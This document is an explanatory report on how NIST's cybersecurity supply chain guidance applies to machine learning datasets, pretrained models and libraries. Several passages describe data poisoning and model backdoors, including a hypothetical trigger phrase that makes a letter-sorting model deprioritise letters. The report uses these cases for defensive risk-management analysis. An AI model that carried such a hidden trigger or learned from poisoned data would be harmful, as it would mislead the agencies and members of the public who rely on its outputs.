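# NIST supply chain risk management for machine learning data, models and libraries

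## What NIST's supply chain guidance covers and why machine learning raises new questions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidelines. Federal law requires it to write information security standards and guidelines for the government's computer systems. These do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree, and organisations outside government may use them voluntarily. Part of this work concerns technology that an organisation buys or borrows instead of making itself. NIST uses the term cybersecurity supply chain risk management (C-SCRM) for finding, assessing and reducing the security risks that come from suppliers and what they supply.

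*Notional Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Federal Information Systems* (Boyens, Paulsen and colleagues, 2012), an early NIST report on supply chain risk management, applies the term "supply chain" to all the organisations, people, processes, products and services involved in a system, from research and design through delivery and operation to disposal. NIST's main document today is Special Publication (SP) 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*. Its current text (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers products and services that may contain malicious functions, be counterfeit, or be vulnerable because they were poorly developed or manufactured. It links these risks to buyers' limited view of how the technology is made. Jon Boyens, quoted in the trade publication MeriTalk, gives the example of a retail chain that suffers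 a data breach because the company maintaining its air conditioning has access to the store's data portal.

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes an attack on ordinary software. Event-Stream was a library, a package of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. A single overworked volunteer maintained it, and users downloaded it two million times a week. The volunteer got tired of the job and handed it to another volunteer, who immediately changed the code. When the altered library became part of a Bitcoin wallet called CoPay, it sent out users' login information so that the attacker could steal their coins.

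The attacker did not need to break into CoPay, because the malicious code came in with a component the wallet already used. Event-Stream's maintainer was also a publisher rather than a supplier. A publisher only makes a component available for download, while a supplier has a contract with the user, who can attach conditions to it and demand answers.

### From the 2012 report to the current text

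NIST released a first draft of the 2012 report in June 2010, with 21 practices. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported at the time that a second draft in March 2012 cut these to ten. The final version followed in October. One of the ten practices was to establish and maintain provenance, the record of where a component came from, who changed it and what went into it. Boyens and colleagues called the set of practices "notional", recommended it for systems whose failure would do the most harm, and asked organisations to try the practices and report back on cost and feasibility. A Special Publication would follow after more research.

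That publication was SP 800-161, which NIST issued in April 2015 for federal agencies. Revision 1, issued in May 2022 in response to a 2021 executive order on the nation's cybersecurity, dropped the word "Federal" from the title. It covers strategies, policies, plans and risk assessments at every level of an organisation, with a sequence of steps that an agency can follow for each product or service. According to NIST (2024), an errata update in November 2024 clarified the guidance on vulnerability advisory reports and software bills of materials (machine-readable lists of the parts in a piece of software), and corrected errors such as misnumbered items.

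The current version of SP 800-161 is still Revision 1, which dates from May 2022 and has since been corrected. The dated list of releases in NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management C-SCRM*, last updated on 12 November 2026, shows no later revision. NIST has also released a fillable version of one questionnaire, in December 2025, and a quick-start guide on researching a potential supplier, SP 1326, in July 2026. The guide still builds on Revision 1.

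Newer NIST material uses the term "super intelligence", or "SI", where older documents use "artificial intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to switch terms, and NIST is updating its communications to comply. The new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, and documents agencies had already issued keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

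### Datasets, pretrained models and libraries

In machine learning, developers give a program examples instead of writing out the rules it follows. A training process then adjusts a large collection of numbers until the program produces the right output for most of the examples. These numbers and the structure that holds them make up the model. Few developers do all of this from scratch. Lohn sorts what they take from others into datasets, pretrained models and libraries. All three are machine learning components in the sense used here, which is that someone else made them and a system depends on them.

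A dataset is an organised collection of examples, often each labelled with the correct answer. *Securing the Digital Commons*, Lohn's (2022) testimony to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives, describes ImageNet as the dominant source of high-resolution images for research. By 2021 it had grown to over 14 million pictures, which people had sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. Lohn reports that building it cost $500,000 and took two and a half years. The professor who built it then gave it away, so a developer with a new application has good reason to start from ImageNet and add only what is missing.

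A pretrained model is one that somebody has already trained and shares as a file. It is useful to other people mainly because they can adapt it to their own tasks. For example, a developer can take a general language model and train it a little further on examples of one task, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the data, money and skill that the original training needed.

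Machine learning libraries provide the code that prepares data, lays out the network, calculates how much to adjust each of the model's parameters during training, and runs the trained model. When Lohn wrote, Google's TensorFlow library contained about 2.5 million lines of code, and users downloaded it about four million times a month from PyPI, the main distribution site for Python packages. Developers use this code by writing a few lines of their own, often without knowing in detail how it works.

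A single machine learning application usually inherits data, models and libraries. In 2016 Google's engineers cut the code of their Translate product from 500,000 lines to 500 by switching to neural networks. The new code mostly linked to data, models and libraries outside it. Someone who inspected only those 500 lines would learn very little about why the product translated a sentence as it did.

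The library, model and dataset also enter the application in different ways. The library is code that runs whenever the application runs, and the model is a file stored beside it. The dataset is normally absent from the finished product and remains only through its effect on the model's parameters, so a list of installed files would not include it. A pretrained model also has its own supply chain, because it was trained on another dataset, with a particular version of a library, and perhaps from an earlier model. Lohn points out that publishers do not always release the training data with the model, and that a dishonest publisher could post a clean dataset after training on a different one.

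A hypothetical language application in the same brief shows how long such a chain can become. It uses the library of Hugging Face, a company that also distributes models and datasets made by others. Almost a thousand people had contributed to that library by 2021, and it depended on TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. Microsoft's GitHub hosted much of the code, Amazon's servers delivered the models, and a Facebook service supplied data. Lohn considers these organisations generally trustworthy, but a developer cannot assume the same of every contributor, labeller and model trainer who works in or through them, and has practically no way of finding out who they all are.

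Some of this is familiar from ordinary open-source software, as Event-Stream shows. Libraries are code, so the existing guidance fits them about as well as it fits other code. It is less clear how the guidance applies to datasets and models. The 2012 report limited its evaluations to elements that "contain programmable logic" and are critical to the system. Read literally, that excludes datasets, and it is unclear whether a model's numbers qualify. Yet an attacker can do harm through either. Poisoning, or altering a small part of a dataset, can make every model trained on it learn something false, while each record still looks normal. A model can also carry a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and reviewers cannot find it by reading code. Lohn told the subcommittees in 2022 that there was "no good way to know if a downloaded model has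 a backdoor", and that backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

### Lohn's proposal for a repository and scores

Two of the ten recommendations in *Poison in the Well* bear directly on NIST's guidance. Lohn first wants the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to list the data, models and libraries that critical systems use most, because nobody has time to examine every component. The second recommendation, which Lohn ranks as more important, is a separate repository of known-good versions of those components. Researchers would score each one by their confidence in its security and reliability. Lohn calls NIST the "natural candidate" to develop the guidelines and evaluation measures, which it could do by adapting or extending its supply chain practices. The 2015 edition of those practices was still current, since the first draft of Revision 1 was only weeks old.

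The idea takes up one paragraph, with no definition of the score, no scale, and no account of what evidence would raise or lower it. "Security and reliability" also covers two different properties. A security score would measure how confident the evaluators are that nobody has tampered with a component and that an attacker cannot exploit it, while a reliability score would measure how dependably the component does its stated job. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a single score would not show which was in doubt.

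Another problem is that the agencies that would draw up the list run many national security systems, and NIST's guidelines apply to those systems only if the officials in charge approve. This is more a practical obstacle than a reason to reject the list, since the officials could agree.

As a fallback, Lohn suggests publishing the list of critical components with a hash for each. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and with a sound method any change to the file gives a different string. Users could then confirm that their copy matches the listed version, but they would still be relying on someone's judgement that the listed version was good.

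In the 2022 testimony, Lohn repeated the call for trusted versions of AI components, to be provided through NIST or the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme for sharing research infrastructure, but did not mention scores. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte asked how the country could avoid adopting a capable foreign model with a flaw hidden in it. Lohn first answered that the country should have competitive models of its own that it trusts. He called detecting backdoors the "ambitious solution" and said it would be unwise to depend on it alone. Obernolte objected that nobody can build a better alternative every time a rival releases something good. Lohn partly agreed, saying that the government should pick the applications it cares about most and stay near the cutting edge in those. A repository has the same limit, because somebody must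 choose what goes into it. Whether it would work in practice also depends on how quickly its contents go out of date.

### The Google precedent

In support of the scoring idea, Lohn remarks that "Google already does something similar for its own projects", but gives no reference. The most likely candidate is Google's private repository of all the open-source packages it uses internally, which Google (2021) described in a February post, four months before the brief came out. In the same post, Google recommends a closer review of packages with a low security "score". Google also names a working group on digital identity that Lohn cites in an endnote, so Lohn probably knew the post.

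The other candidate is Scorecards, which Lewandowski, Lorenc and Arya (2020) presented for Google's security team in *Security scorecards for open source projects*. It automatically generates a security score for an open-source project from checks such as whether the project has a written security policy, reviews code changes and tests continuously. Each check returns a yes or a no, with a confidence figure. Scorecards is closer to Lohn's idea of a score than the private repository is, but it was a public tool for anyone's projects, whereas Google maintains the repository for its own.

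Either way, the precedent is narrower than the proposal, because both practices deal with software packages and neither post describes a way to score a dataset or a trained model. Scorecards also measures how carefully people develop a project, which is only indirect evidence about whether a given release is safe. That evidence is still useful, since Google considers the vast majority of vulnerabilities to be honest mistakes. It is less useful in a case like Event-Stream, where the decisive event was a change of maintainer. Google's post lists changes of ownership among the things that users should hear about. Even with its resources, Google found it hard to keep up with all the updates. It has since opened part of the arrangement to customers through Google Cloud's *Assured Open Source Software*, which offers more than 2,500 of the Java and Python packages that Google itself uses and secures,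 including TensorFlow.

### An agency that sorts letters

Suppose a federal agency wants software to send each incoming letter to the right office. Its staff download a pretrained language model from a hub, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets uploaded by many publishers. They fine-tune the model on a public dataset of letters labelled by subject, then run it on the agency's own server with open-source libraries. The agency's programmers write perhaps a few hundred lines of code to connect the parts.

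Each component could fail differently. If someone had changed labels in the public dataset, the model might learn to send complaints about one subject to an office that never answers them. A backdoor in the downloaded model might cause it to place any letter containing a certain odd phrase last in the queue, while routing all other letters correctly. A flaw in a library might let someone who sent a specially made attachment run commands on the server and read everyone's correspondence. The system could also fail without an attacker. If the model learned mostly from short, tidy business letters, it might do badly on long, handwritten ones that the agency has scanned.

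The agency has no contract with any of the publishers. It can write to the person who uploaded the model, but that person may not reply, and may have built on someone else's model without knowing what data went into it.

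## The NIST process, step by step

An agency like the one with the letter-sorting software can use SP 800-161 to decide which supply chain risks matter, who should deal with them, and what to write down. Boyens and colleagues expect each organisation to adapt the process to its size, resources and risks rather than follow a single route.

### Who has to follow the guidance

NIST wrote SP 800-161 under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes it responsible for developing security standards and guidelines for federal systems. The guide is also consistent with Circular A-130, the information management policy that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for federal agencies. OMB has required agencies to manage supply chain risks in their information technology since 2016, according to *Information Technology* (2020), an audit by the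 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. A 2018 law added supply chain risk to FISMA, so agencies must also report on the progress and effectiveness of their work on it.

Federal agencies therefore have to manage these risks, but they have a lot of freedom in how they do it. The guide is voluntary for private companies, but an agency that buys from one can write parts of it into the contract and require the company to pass those requirements on to its subcontractors.

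### Three levels of an organisation

At Level 1, the enterprise level, senior executives such as the chief information officer and the chief acquisition officer write a strategy and policy for the whole organisation and decide how much risk it should take. They can also set up a central office of specialists who assess products and suppliers for the rest of the organisation. Boyens and colleagues think this arrangement suits large, complex organisations best.

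Level 2 is the mission and business process level. Programme managers, engineers and purchasing staff adapt the strategy to one area of work, such as answering the public's letters. They also need policies for risks that the usual checks miss. The guide's example is open-source software, which staff can obtain without going through a purchasing office.

Level 3, the operational level, concerns a single system. System owners, architects, developers and contracting officers choose its safeguards and write its supply chain plan. In the letter-sorting example, they would know that the model came from a hub, but an executive would probably not know unless they reported it.

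Policy therefore passes down through the levels and information about risks passes up, often in a risk register, a running list of risks with an estimate for each. A draft NIST guide from October 2026, Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, explains how executives can use these registers to see all the organisation's risks together. Simply adding up the entries can overstate the total, for example when ten system owners each record the same possible failure of a shared library and their estimates of the harm overlap.

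### Framing, assessing, responding and monitoring

The same four-step cycle runs at every level. The steps can overlap, and different people may work on them at the same time.

In framing, the organisation sets out its assumptions about threats, its constraints (such as laws and budgets) and its priorities before anyone examines a particular product. It also states its risk appetite, the kinds and amount of risk it is willing to take to meet its goals, and turns this into more specific limits called risk tolerances. In one of the guide's examples, an organisation that needs its systems to run around the clock has a low risk appetite. It tolerates at most a 5% probability that a service provider's downtime causes disruptions more than 10% beyond what the contract allows. The agency with the letters might likewise tolerate a 5% chance per year that a faulty component delays the post by more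 than a week.

Assessment starts with criticality, or how much harm would follow if a component failed or was compromised. Boyens and colleagues added this task to NIST's general risk management process so that staff can focus on the most critical components, and they recommend reviewing the results at least once a year. Staff then look for threats, such as criminals, floods or shoddy workmanship, and for vulnerabilities, the weaknesses through which a threat could do damage. They use both to estimate how likely harm is within a given period and how bad it would be.

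Likelihood is the hardest part to assess. An organisation can often judge the likelihood of an accident by looking at how frequently similar things have happened, but for an attack it has to judge what an adversary wants, can do and is likely to target. Boyens and colleagues describe likelihood as "a weighted factor based on a subjective analysis", so two competent assessors could reach different figures for the same component.

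In the response step, the organisation can accept, avoid, reduce, share or transfer a risk. The agency could avoid the risk of a backdoored model by not using the model, or reduce the risk by having clerks check a sample of the letters. In the monitoring step, staff check whether the chosen safeguards still work and whether the system, the supply chain or the threats have changed. If a safeguard no longer works or something has changed, they may return to an earlier step.

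For a single system, staff combine this cycle with NIST's older Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. They categorise the system as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm that would result if someone read, altered or blocked access to its information. They then select, implement and assess safeguards before a senior official decides whether the system may operate.

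### A worked example: a flaw in a reused component

Appendix C of the guide has six fictional scenarios that show how to record all this. They involve foreign influence over suppliers, counterfeits, industrial espionage, malicious code, an innocent mistake by staff, and vulnerable components that a company has reused. The last is closest to the situation of a developer who builds on other people's libraries.

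In it, "ABC Company" sells software that other companies use to store and analyse sensitive financial information. The product contains Apache Struts, a real and widely used open-source component. The maintainers of Struts have fixed a vulnerability, but ABC's frequent updates did not include the fix. ABC checks the code its staff write quite carefully but has not kept track of the code it reuses.

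The company first writes down the threat, which is that criminals could use the known flaw to install their own code in customers' copies of the product, then extract and sell the unpublished finances of publicly traded companies. It also writes down the outcome, in which the criminals compromise more than ten major customers, ABC's share price falls by 5%, some customers sue and others leave.

The company then estimates the impact at $350 million and the likelihood at 20% per year. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $70 million a year, which NIST calls the risk exposure. ABC's risk committee has set the acceptable level at $20 million, so the company has to respond.

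The company chooses four measures: training its developers, checking reused components for known vulnerabilities, keeping an inventory of components, and monitoring them continuously so it can install fixes quickly. The recorded costs of the training, inventory and monitoring total $2.5 million to $3.5 million. The company estimates that the likelihood will fall to 5%, while the impact of a successful attack stays the same.

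| | Before the response | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a successful attack | $350 million | $350 million |
| Likelihood per year | 20% | 5% |
| Risk exposure | $70 million | $17.5 million |
| Acceptable level | $20 million | $20 million |

The numbers are good reason to spend the money, because reducing the likelihood by a single percentage point would lower the expected loss by $3.5 million a year, as much as the highest estimate of the costs. They are a much weaker reason to accept the remaining risk. If the likelihood fell to 6% instead of 5%, the exposure would be $21 million and the company would miss its target. Boyens and colleagues do not explain how the fictional company arrived at either percentage.

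The target is also a problem because the committee says it is unwilling to lose more than $20 million in a single event, and a successful attack would still cost $350 million. The $17.5 million is an average over many possible years, most of which have no losses. To meet the committee's limit, taken literally, ABC would have to reduce the damage an attack could do, for example by keeping less data in one place, and none of the four measures does that.

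An organisation can also rate risk in words instead of money. In the malicious code scenario, a contractor's disgruntled employee hides code in traffic navigation software. ABC rates both impact and likelihood as high, then spends $2.5 million on safeguards, which lowers the likelihood to low and leaves a moderate risk. Words are easier to use when nobody has good figures, and an agency that sorts letters would probably have to use them too. However, nobody can tell afterwards how much risk "moderate" stands for.

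### The supply chain controls

ABC's inventory and its checks on reused components are examples of controls, the safeguards listed in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The catalogue groups controls into families, and Appendix A of SP 800-161 explains how to apply the controls to supply chains. One family, SR, covers only supply chain risk management. The appendix lists 13 SR controls, the last of which is not in the catalogue. Five of them show what the family involves in practice.

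- **Provenance (SR-4).** The organisation records the provenance of systems, components and "associated data". For software, it should consider producing a digitally signed bill of materials. Boyens and colleagues warn against treating these lists as a substitute for managing vulnerabilities or assessing suppliers, and doubt that they help organisations that cannot analyse them.
- **Supplier assessments (SR-6).** Staff gather information about a supplier's security, quality and trustworthiness, and judge it against the same basic factors each time, so that they can compare suppliers with one another and over time.
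- **Notification agreements (SR-8).** The organisation requires its suppliers to make agreements with the companies behind a critical product, so that news of a compromise reaches the people who depend on it.
- **Inspection (SR-10).** Staff examine critical components for signs of tampering before first use and at intervals afterwards. They also put inspection requirements into contracts.
- **Supplier inventory (SR-13).** The organisation lists its direct suppliers. Each entry has a contract or order number, a description of what the supplier provides, the systems that use it, and how critical it is.

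Several of these are designed for commercial relationships. A free model comes with no contract number to enter in the inventory, and its publisher has no obligation to notify anyone. Provenance may be easier to apply, since "associated data" could reasonably include a training dataset.

Boyens and colleagues also mark some controls as a baseline, a starting set for any organisation. They built it by adding some controls to NIST's existing baseline for low-impact systems. It includes eight of the 13 SR controls, among them notification agreements and inspection, but omits provenance, supplier assessments and the supplier inventory. An organisation that stopped at the baseline could therefore leave out the controls that deal most directly with where a component came from.

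### The plan for a single system

Another of these controls, SR-2, requires the people responsible for a system to write a C-SCRM plan for it. NIST's current guide to writing one is SP 800-18 Revision 2, *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems*, by Licata, McWhite and colleagues (2026), which came out on 30 June 2026 and replaced a version from February 2006. NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans* explains that the revision covers connected security, privacy and C-SCRM plans and ties their contents to the steps of the Risk Management Framework.

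Together, these plans describe what belongs to the system, which other systems it connects to, how data moves between them, and who is responsible for what. According to NIST's summary of the 2025 draft, they also record the controls already in place and those staff intend to add. The draft came with an example outline for a C-SCRM plan and a list of roles. The final version also points agencies towards risk information that computers can process, MeriTalk reports. That could help with a system that has hundreds of open-source components, because nobody can keep a list of them up to date by hand for long.

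SP 800-161 has its own template, which shows more clearly what a finished C-SCRM plan looks like. The template begins with the system's purpose, the kinds of information the system handles and the harm a breach could cause. It then includes diagrams, an inventory of components, connections to other systems, and an explanation of how the organisation carries out each control. The plan names the people to contact, including those at the suppliers, and sets out what to do in an emergency, when the chief information officer can waive the normal purchasing checks. A responsible official signs the plan, and staff update it at least at each major stage in the system's life and whenever there is significant contracting.

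The template's suggested inventory includes version and licence numbers, but also barcodes, serial numbers and the rack where a piece of equipment stands. Its sample system is a document management product that the organisation bought directly from a verified American supplier and that uses no third-party code libraries. The letter-sorting system is close to the opposite, because it consists almost entirely of components made by strangers.

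### Building up a programme and measuring it

No organisation can do all of this at once, so Boyens and colleagues sort their recommended practices into three groups. The 19 foundational practices come first and include winning senior leaders' support, setting up a dedicated team, identifying critical products and suppliers, and tracking the software components inside products. The 12 sustaining practices build on these. At this stage, an organisation might visit critical suppliers or ask for formal security certificates, write its requirements into contracts, and include suppliers in its disaster planning.

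The last four, the enhancing practices, are automating the work, estimating risks with probabilities, using early-warning indicators, and working with others to improve methods. Calculations like ABC's, with a percentage and a dollar figure for each risk, therefore belong to the most advanced stage. An agency still working on the foundational practices would have trouble producing them for ordinary software, and more trouble for a downloaded model.

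Organisations can rate their progress on the four tiers of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks. At Tier 1, an organisation does not understand its exposure to supply chain risks. At Tier 4, it exchanges information with its partners almost in real time and acts on that information before something goes wrong.

More specific measures start from what the people who will use them need to know. Staff review the organisation's goals, policies and existing data. They then work out how to measure three things: how much of the programme is in place, how well it works, and what difference it makes to the organisation. Suitable topics depend on the level:

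- At Level 1, executives might follow how quickly the rest of the organisation adopts their policy.
- At Level 2, managers might look at whether their efforts to reduce risk are succeeding.
- At Level 3, staff might check whether each control has a sound design, works in practice and is worth its cost.

Each measure should have a target and use data that staff can realistically collect. For instance, the agency with the letters could count how many of its downloaded components appear in its inventory and aim to have all of them listed by the end of the year.

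These measures describe how well an organisation manages its supply chain. They are useful for running a programme, but they are not the scores that Lohn proposed. An agency could have a complete inventory, excellent policies and a Tier 4 rating and still use a model with a backdoor that none of its checks can find.

### How far federal agencies have carried it out

GAO looked at 23 civilian agencies in its December 2020 audit. Its auditors chose seven practices from NIST's guidance that they considered foundational:

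- executive oversight
- an agency-wide strategy
- a way to identify and document supply chains
- agency-wide risk assessments
- reviews of potential suppliers
- security requirements for suppliers
- procedures to detect counterfeit or compromised products before use

None of the 23 agencies had fully implemented all seven practices, and 14 had not implemented any. The most common practice was in place at only six agencies, and each of the others at three or fewer, including one that was in place at none.

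The auditors mainly compared the practices with agencies' policies, procedures and other documents. This could make the agencies look worse than they were if staff did sensible things that nobody had written down, or better if the written procedures had little effect on what staff did. The audit measured whether agencies had a process, so it cannot show how many bad components got through.

Agency officials most often blamed a lack of federal guidance. Several agencies were waiting for the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which Congress set up in 2018 to coordinate this work across the government. GAO was not persuaded, because NIST's guide had been available since 2015 and OMB's requirement had applied since 2016. The agencies' response suggests that new guidance on datasets and models would not be enough to get agencies to check them.

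GAO made 145 recommendations, and 17 of the agencies agreed with all those they received. By May 2021, six agencies had sent updates, but none had fully implemented the recommendations, HSToday reported. These figures predate Revision 1, and agencies may have made considerable progress since.

The Department of Defense, which GAO audited separately, had made more progress. By May 2023 it had fully implemented four of the seven practices and partly implemented the other three, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Those three were the strategy, the reviews of potential suppliers and the procedures for detecting counterfeit and compromised products. GAO has since closed its recommendation on the strategy, after the department took further action in July 2024.

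The Department of Energy was one of the 23 agencies in the 2020 audit. In January 2026, its Office of Inspector General reported that the department still needed to do more about supply chain risks in its information technology.

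## Extending the guidance to data, models and libraries

NIST's controls would fit some components of an agency's letter-sorting software much better than others. Most apply to a library as written. Many could also apply to a model or a dataset, but staff would first have to decide what a word like "authenticity" or "testing" means for something that is neither equipment nor ordinary code. The controls barely address the problem that training data can change how a model behaves while the code stays the same.

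### Sorting the controls

Eleven controls from NIST's catalogue show the pattern. "Same" means staff can apply the control as it stands, "adapt" means they have to reinterpret it, and "none" means there is nothing for the control to apply to. The last row lists two tasks that no control in the catalogue covers.

| Control | Library | Model | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Same | Same | Same |
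| Integrity checks (SI-7) | Same | Same | Same |
| Baseline configuration (CM-2) | Same | Adapt: record the exact file and settings | Adapt: record the version and how staff prepared it |
| Impact analyses (CM-4) | Same | Adapt: retest behaviour even after small changes | Adapt: treat new training data as a change to the system |
| Provenance (SR-4) | Same | Adapt: include earlier models and training data | Adapt: include the people who collected and labelled it |
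| Supplier assessments (SR-6) | Adapt: assess the project and its maintainers | Adapt: assess the publisher and those it borrowed from | Adapt: assess the publisher and its sources |
| Inspection (SR-10) | Same | Adapt: examine the file and test what the model does | Adapt: examine samples of records and labels |
| Component authenticity (SR-11) | Same | Adapt: confirm that the named publisher released this file | Adapt: confirm that the named publisher released this version |
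| Malicious code protection (SI-3) | Same | Adapt: search the model file for hidden code | Adapt: search the files for malware, which will not reveal false labels |
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) | Same | Adapt: scan the file and the software that loads it | None: a poisoned record is not a software flaw |
| Developer testing (SA-11) | Same | Adapt: measure behaviour on many inputs | None: a dataset does nothing until a model learns from it |
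| No existing control | Not needed | Look for behaviour planted during training | Look for poisoned records before training |

The guidance suits libraries well because they are code, with version numbers, public lists of known flaws and established ways of testing. Supplier assessment is the exception when volunteers give a library away, because staff then have to judge how the project works and who can change it, as Event-Stream's users might have done.

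NIST designed the component authenticity control to keep out counterfeits, such as a cheap chip sold under a well-known manufacturer's name. A copied chip may be worse than the original, but an exact copy of a model file works just as well. For a model, authenticity means that the file is the one the named publisher released, which a digital signature can verify. A signature does not protect against a backdoor that the publisher planted before release, because the file with the backdoor is the authentic one.

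The developer testing control requires developers to plan tests, run them and fix the flaws they find. Testers of a library can measure how much of its code the tests have run. That measure is almost meaningless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same few calculations. Testers must instead estimate how often the model is right on the kind of input it will receive in use. A backdoor that responds only to one odd phrase will not lower this estimate if no test input contains the phrase. The control also assumes that the developer will test on request, but someone who only publishes a component has no obligation to do so.

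If someone changes the labels on a few hundred letters in the public dataset before the agency downloads it, the agency's code and libraries are unaffected. Its fine-tuned model differs from the one that clean data would have produced, but staff don't have that other model to compare it with. The closest control is input validation (SI-10), under which a system checks that incoming data have the expected form and contain permitted values. A housing complaint labeled "parking" passes this check because it is a real letter with a permitted label.

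### SP 800-218A and secure development

NIST's most detailed finished guidance on these questions is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, July 2024), which NIST numbers SP 800-218A. It supplements the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of practices for people who write or buy software, and goes through the framework task by task to add what is specific to AI. NIST produced it for a 2023 executive order on AI. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still lists the supplement as final.

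Its 48 tasks allow a rough count of how much is new. Booth and colleagues took 42 from the existing framework and reworded only three of them. They added advice about AI to 30 of the remaining 39 and left nine alone. Six tasks are entirely new:

- monitoring how software behaves in the places where people develop it
- protecting training and testing data from unauthorised access and changes
- protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces
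- analysing data for poisoning, bias and tampering before use
- tracking where data came from, and recording which data have no known origin
- including adversarial samples, inputs that someone has designed to fool a model, in training and testing data

Most of the six tasks apply familiar safeguards, such as monitoring and access limits, to data and models. Only analyzing data and using adversarial samples are quite different. Even so, finding a few hundred bad records among millions could take more work than many of the other tasks together.

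The key task for third-party components is that developers should check that they meet their requirements. Booth and colleagues kept the original wording of this task and gave it high priority. Their AI-specific advice is to verify the integrity, provenance and security of any acquired model or dataset before using it, and to scan and test acquired models for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The supplement also suggests that buyers and producers agree who is responsible for each task and how each party will show that it has done its share.

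Booth and colleagues accept that provenance is sometimes unknown and ask developers to record when it is. The agency could therefore follow this recommendation even if the model's publisher never replied to its letter, but it would learn nothing new about the data. They also recommend scanning every model for backdoors but don't name a method. They describe their recommendations as the "what" and say that NIST may add examples of the "how" in a later version.

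The supplement is also limited in scope. It covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and dual-use foundation models, which are very large general models that could seriously endanger security or public health. It covers development, including fine-tuning, but not the later operation of a system. A model that only picks an office for each letter may fall outside this scope, but an agency could still follow the advice.

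NIST is also revising the underlying framework, and published a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on 17 December 2025. NIST's summary of the changes lists two new practices, one on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates, along with new examples and updated references to SP 800-53 and SP 800-161. Neither practice is specific to AI, but the one on updates would be useful for models. It recommends that customers control when an update takes effect, and a new version of a model can behave differently on inputs that the old one handled well. NIST planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026, but its project page still presents Version 1.1 as the final version.

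### The control overlays

SP 800-218A is organised around development tasks, while federal agencies choose safeguards from the controls in SP 800-53. To apply those controls to AI, NIST is writing a series of overlays, each adapting a set of controls to one kind of system. The series will cover generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and developers.

In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. The overlay would cover the letter-sorting software. One of the outline's two examples is a system that screens job applicants' CVs and learns from later hiring decisions, so it too depends on what members of the public send in.

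The outline covers 11 controls in detail and lists 48 more as candidates. NIST rewrote the explanatory discussion for all 11 and, for vulnerability scanning, suggested when to scan, but it did not change the requirement in any of them. This is fairly good evidence that NIST thinks the existing controls can be extended to much of machine learning, although the outline is an early draft in which NIST asks readers whether the catalogue needs new ones.

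Some of the rewritten discussions give an agency more guidance than the originals. Under baseline configuration, staff would record the model and its data preparation steps as well as the servers and software. Under impact analyses, they would consider how a change affects the model's behaviour, because even a minor change could make it biased or less accurate.

The discussion of quality metrics, SA-15(1), is the part of the outline closest to the scores Lohn proposed. It suggests that an organisation set "acceptable levels of trust and reliability" for training data and algorithms, and says that it should not deploy a model that falls short. Each organisation chooses its own metrics and pass marks, so a model that passed at one agency could fail at another. A shared score would require every organisation to use the same metrics and pass marks.

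The outline has much less on suppliers. It only names provenance and component authenticity in the list of candidate controls, and it omits the other controls in the SR family. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system, which may explain some of the omissions. It also assumes that developers test in the same way whether they work inside the organisation or for an outside vendor, but neither case covers a free model whose publisher has no obligations to the organisation.

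NIST planned to publish full drafts of an introduction and this first overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project's renamed page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as its latest document. An earlier version of the page also proposed a mapping between the SP 800-53 controls and the practices in SP 800-218A. NIST marked the mapping "resources pending", so for now agencies have to connect the two themselves.

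### The Cyber AI Profile and the AI Risk Management Framework

A profile resembles an overlay but starts from the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as knowing which suppliers matter most, instead of from individual controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published on 16 December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and attacks that use AI.

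Supply chain risk management is one of six categories that the profile takes from the framework's governance section. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the profile adds AI considerations to these categories and suggests one of three priority levels for each outcome. The priority levels could help an organisation decide where to start. They do not show how to check a particular dataset, because each outcome specifies a result but not a method for achieving it.

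The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which also uses the new term, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next step is an initial public draft, according to the National Law Review. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a January workshop raised the need for consistent terms and for guidance on specific risks. They also discussed how to keep the profile stable, which is difficult when the technology changes faster than NIST can finish a document.

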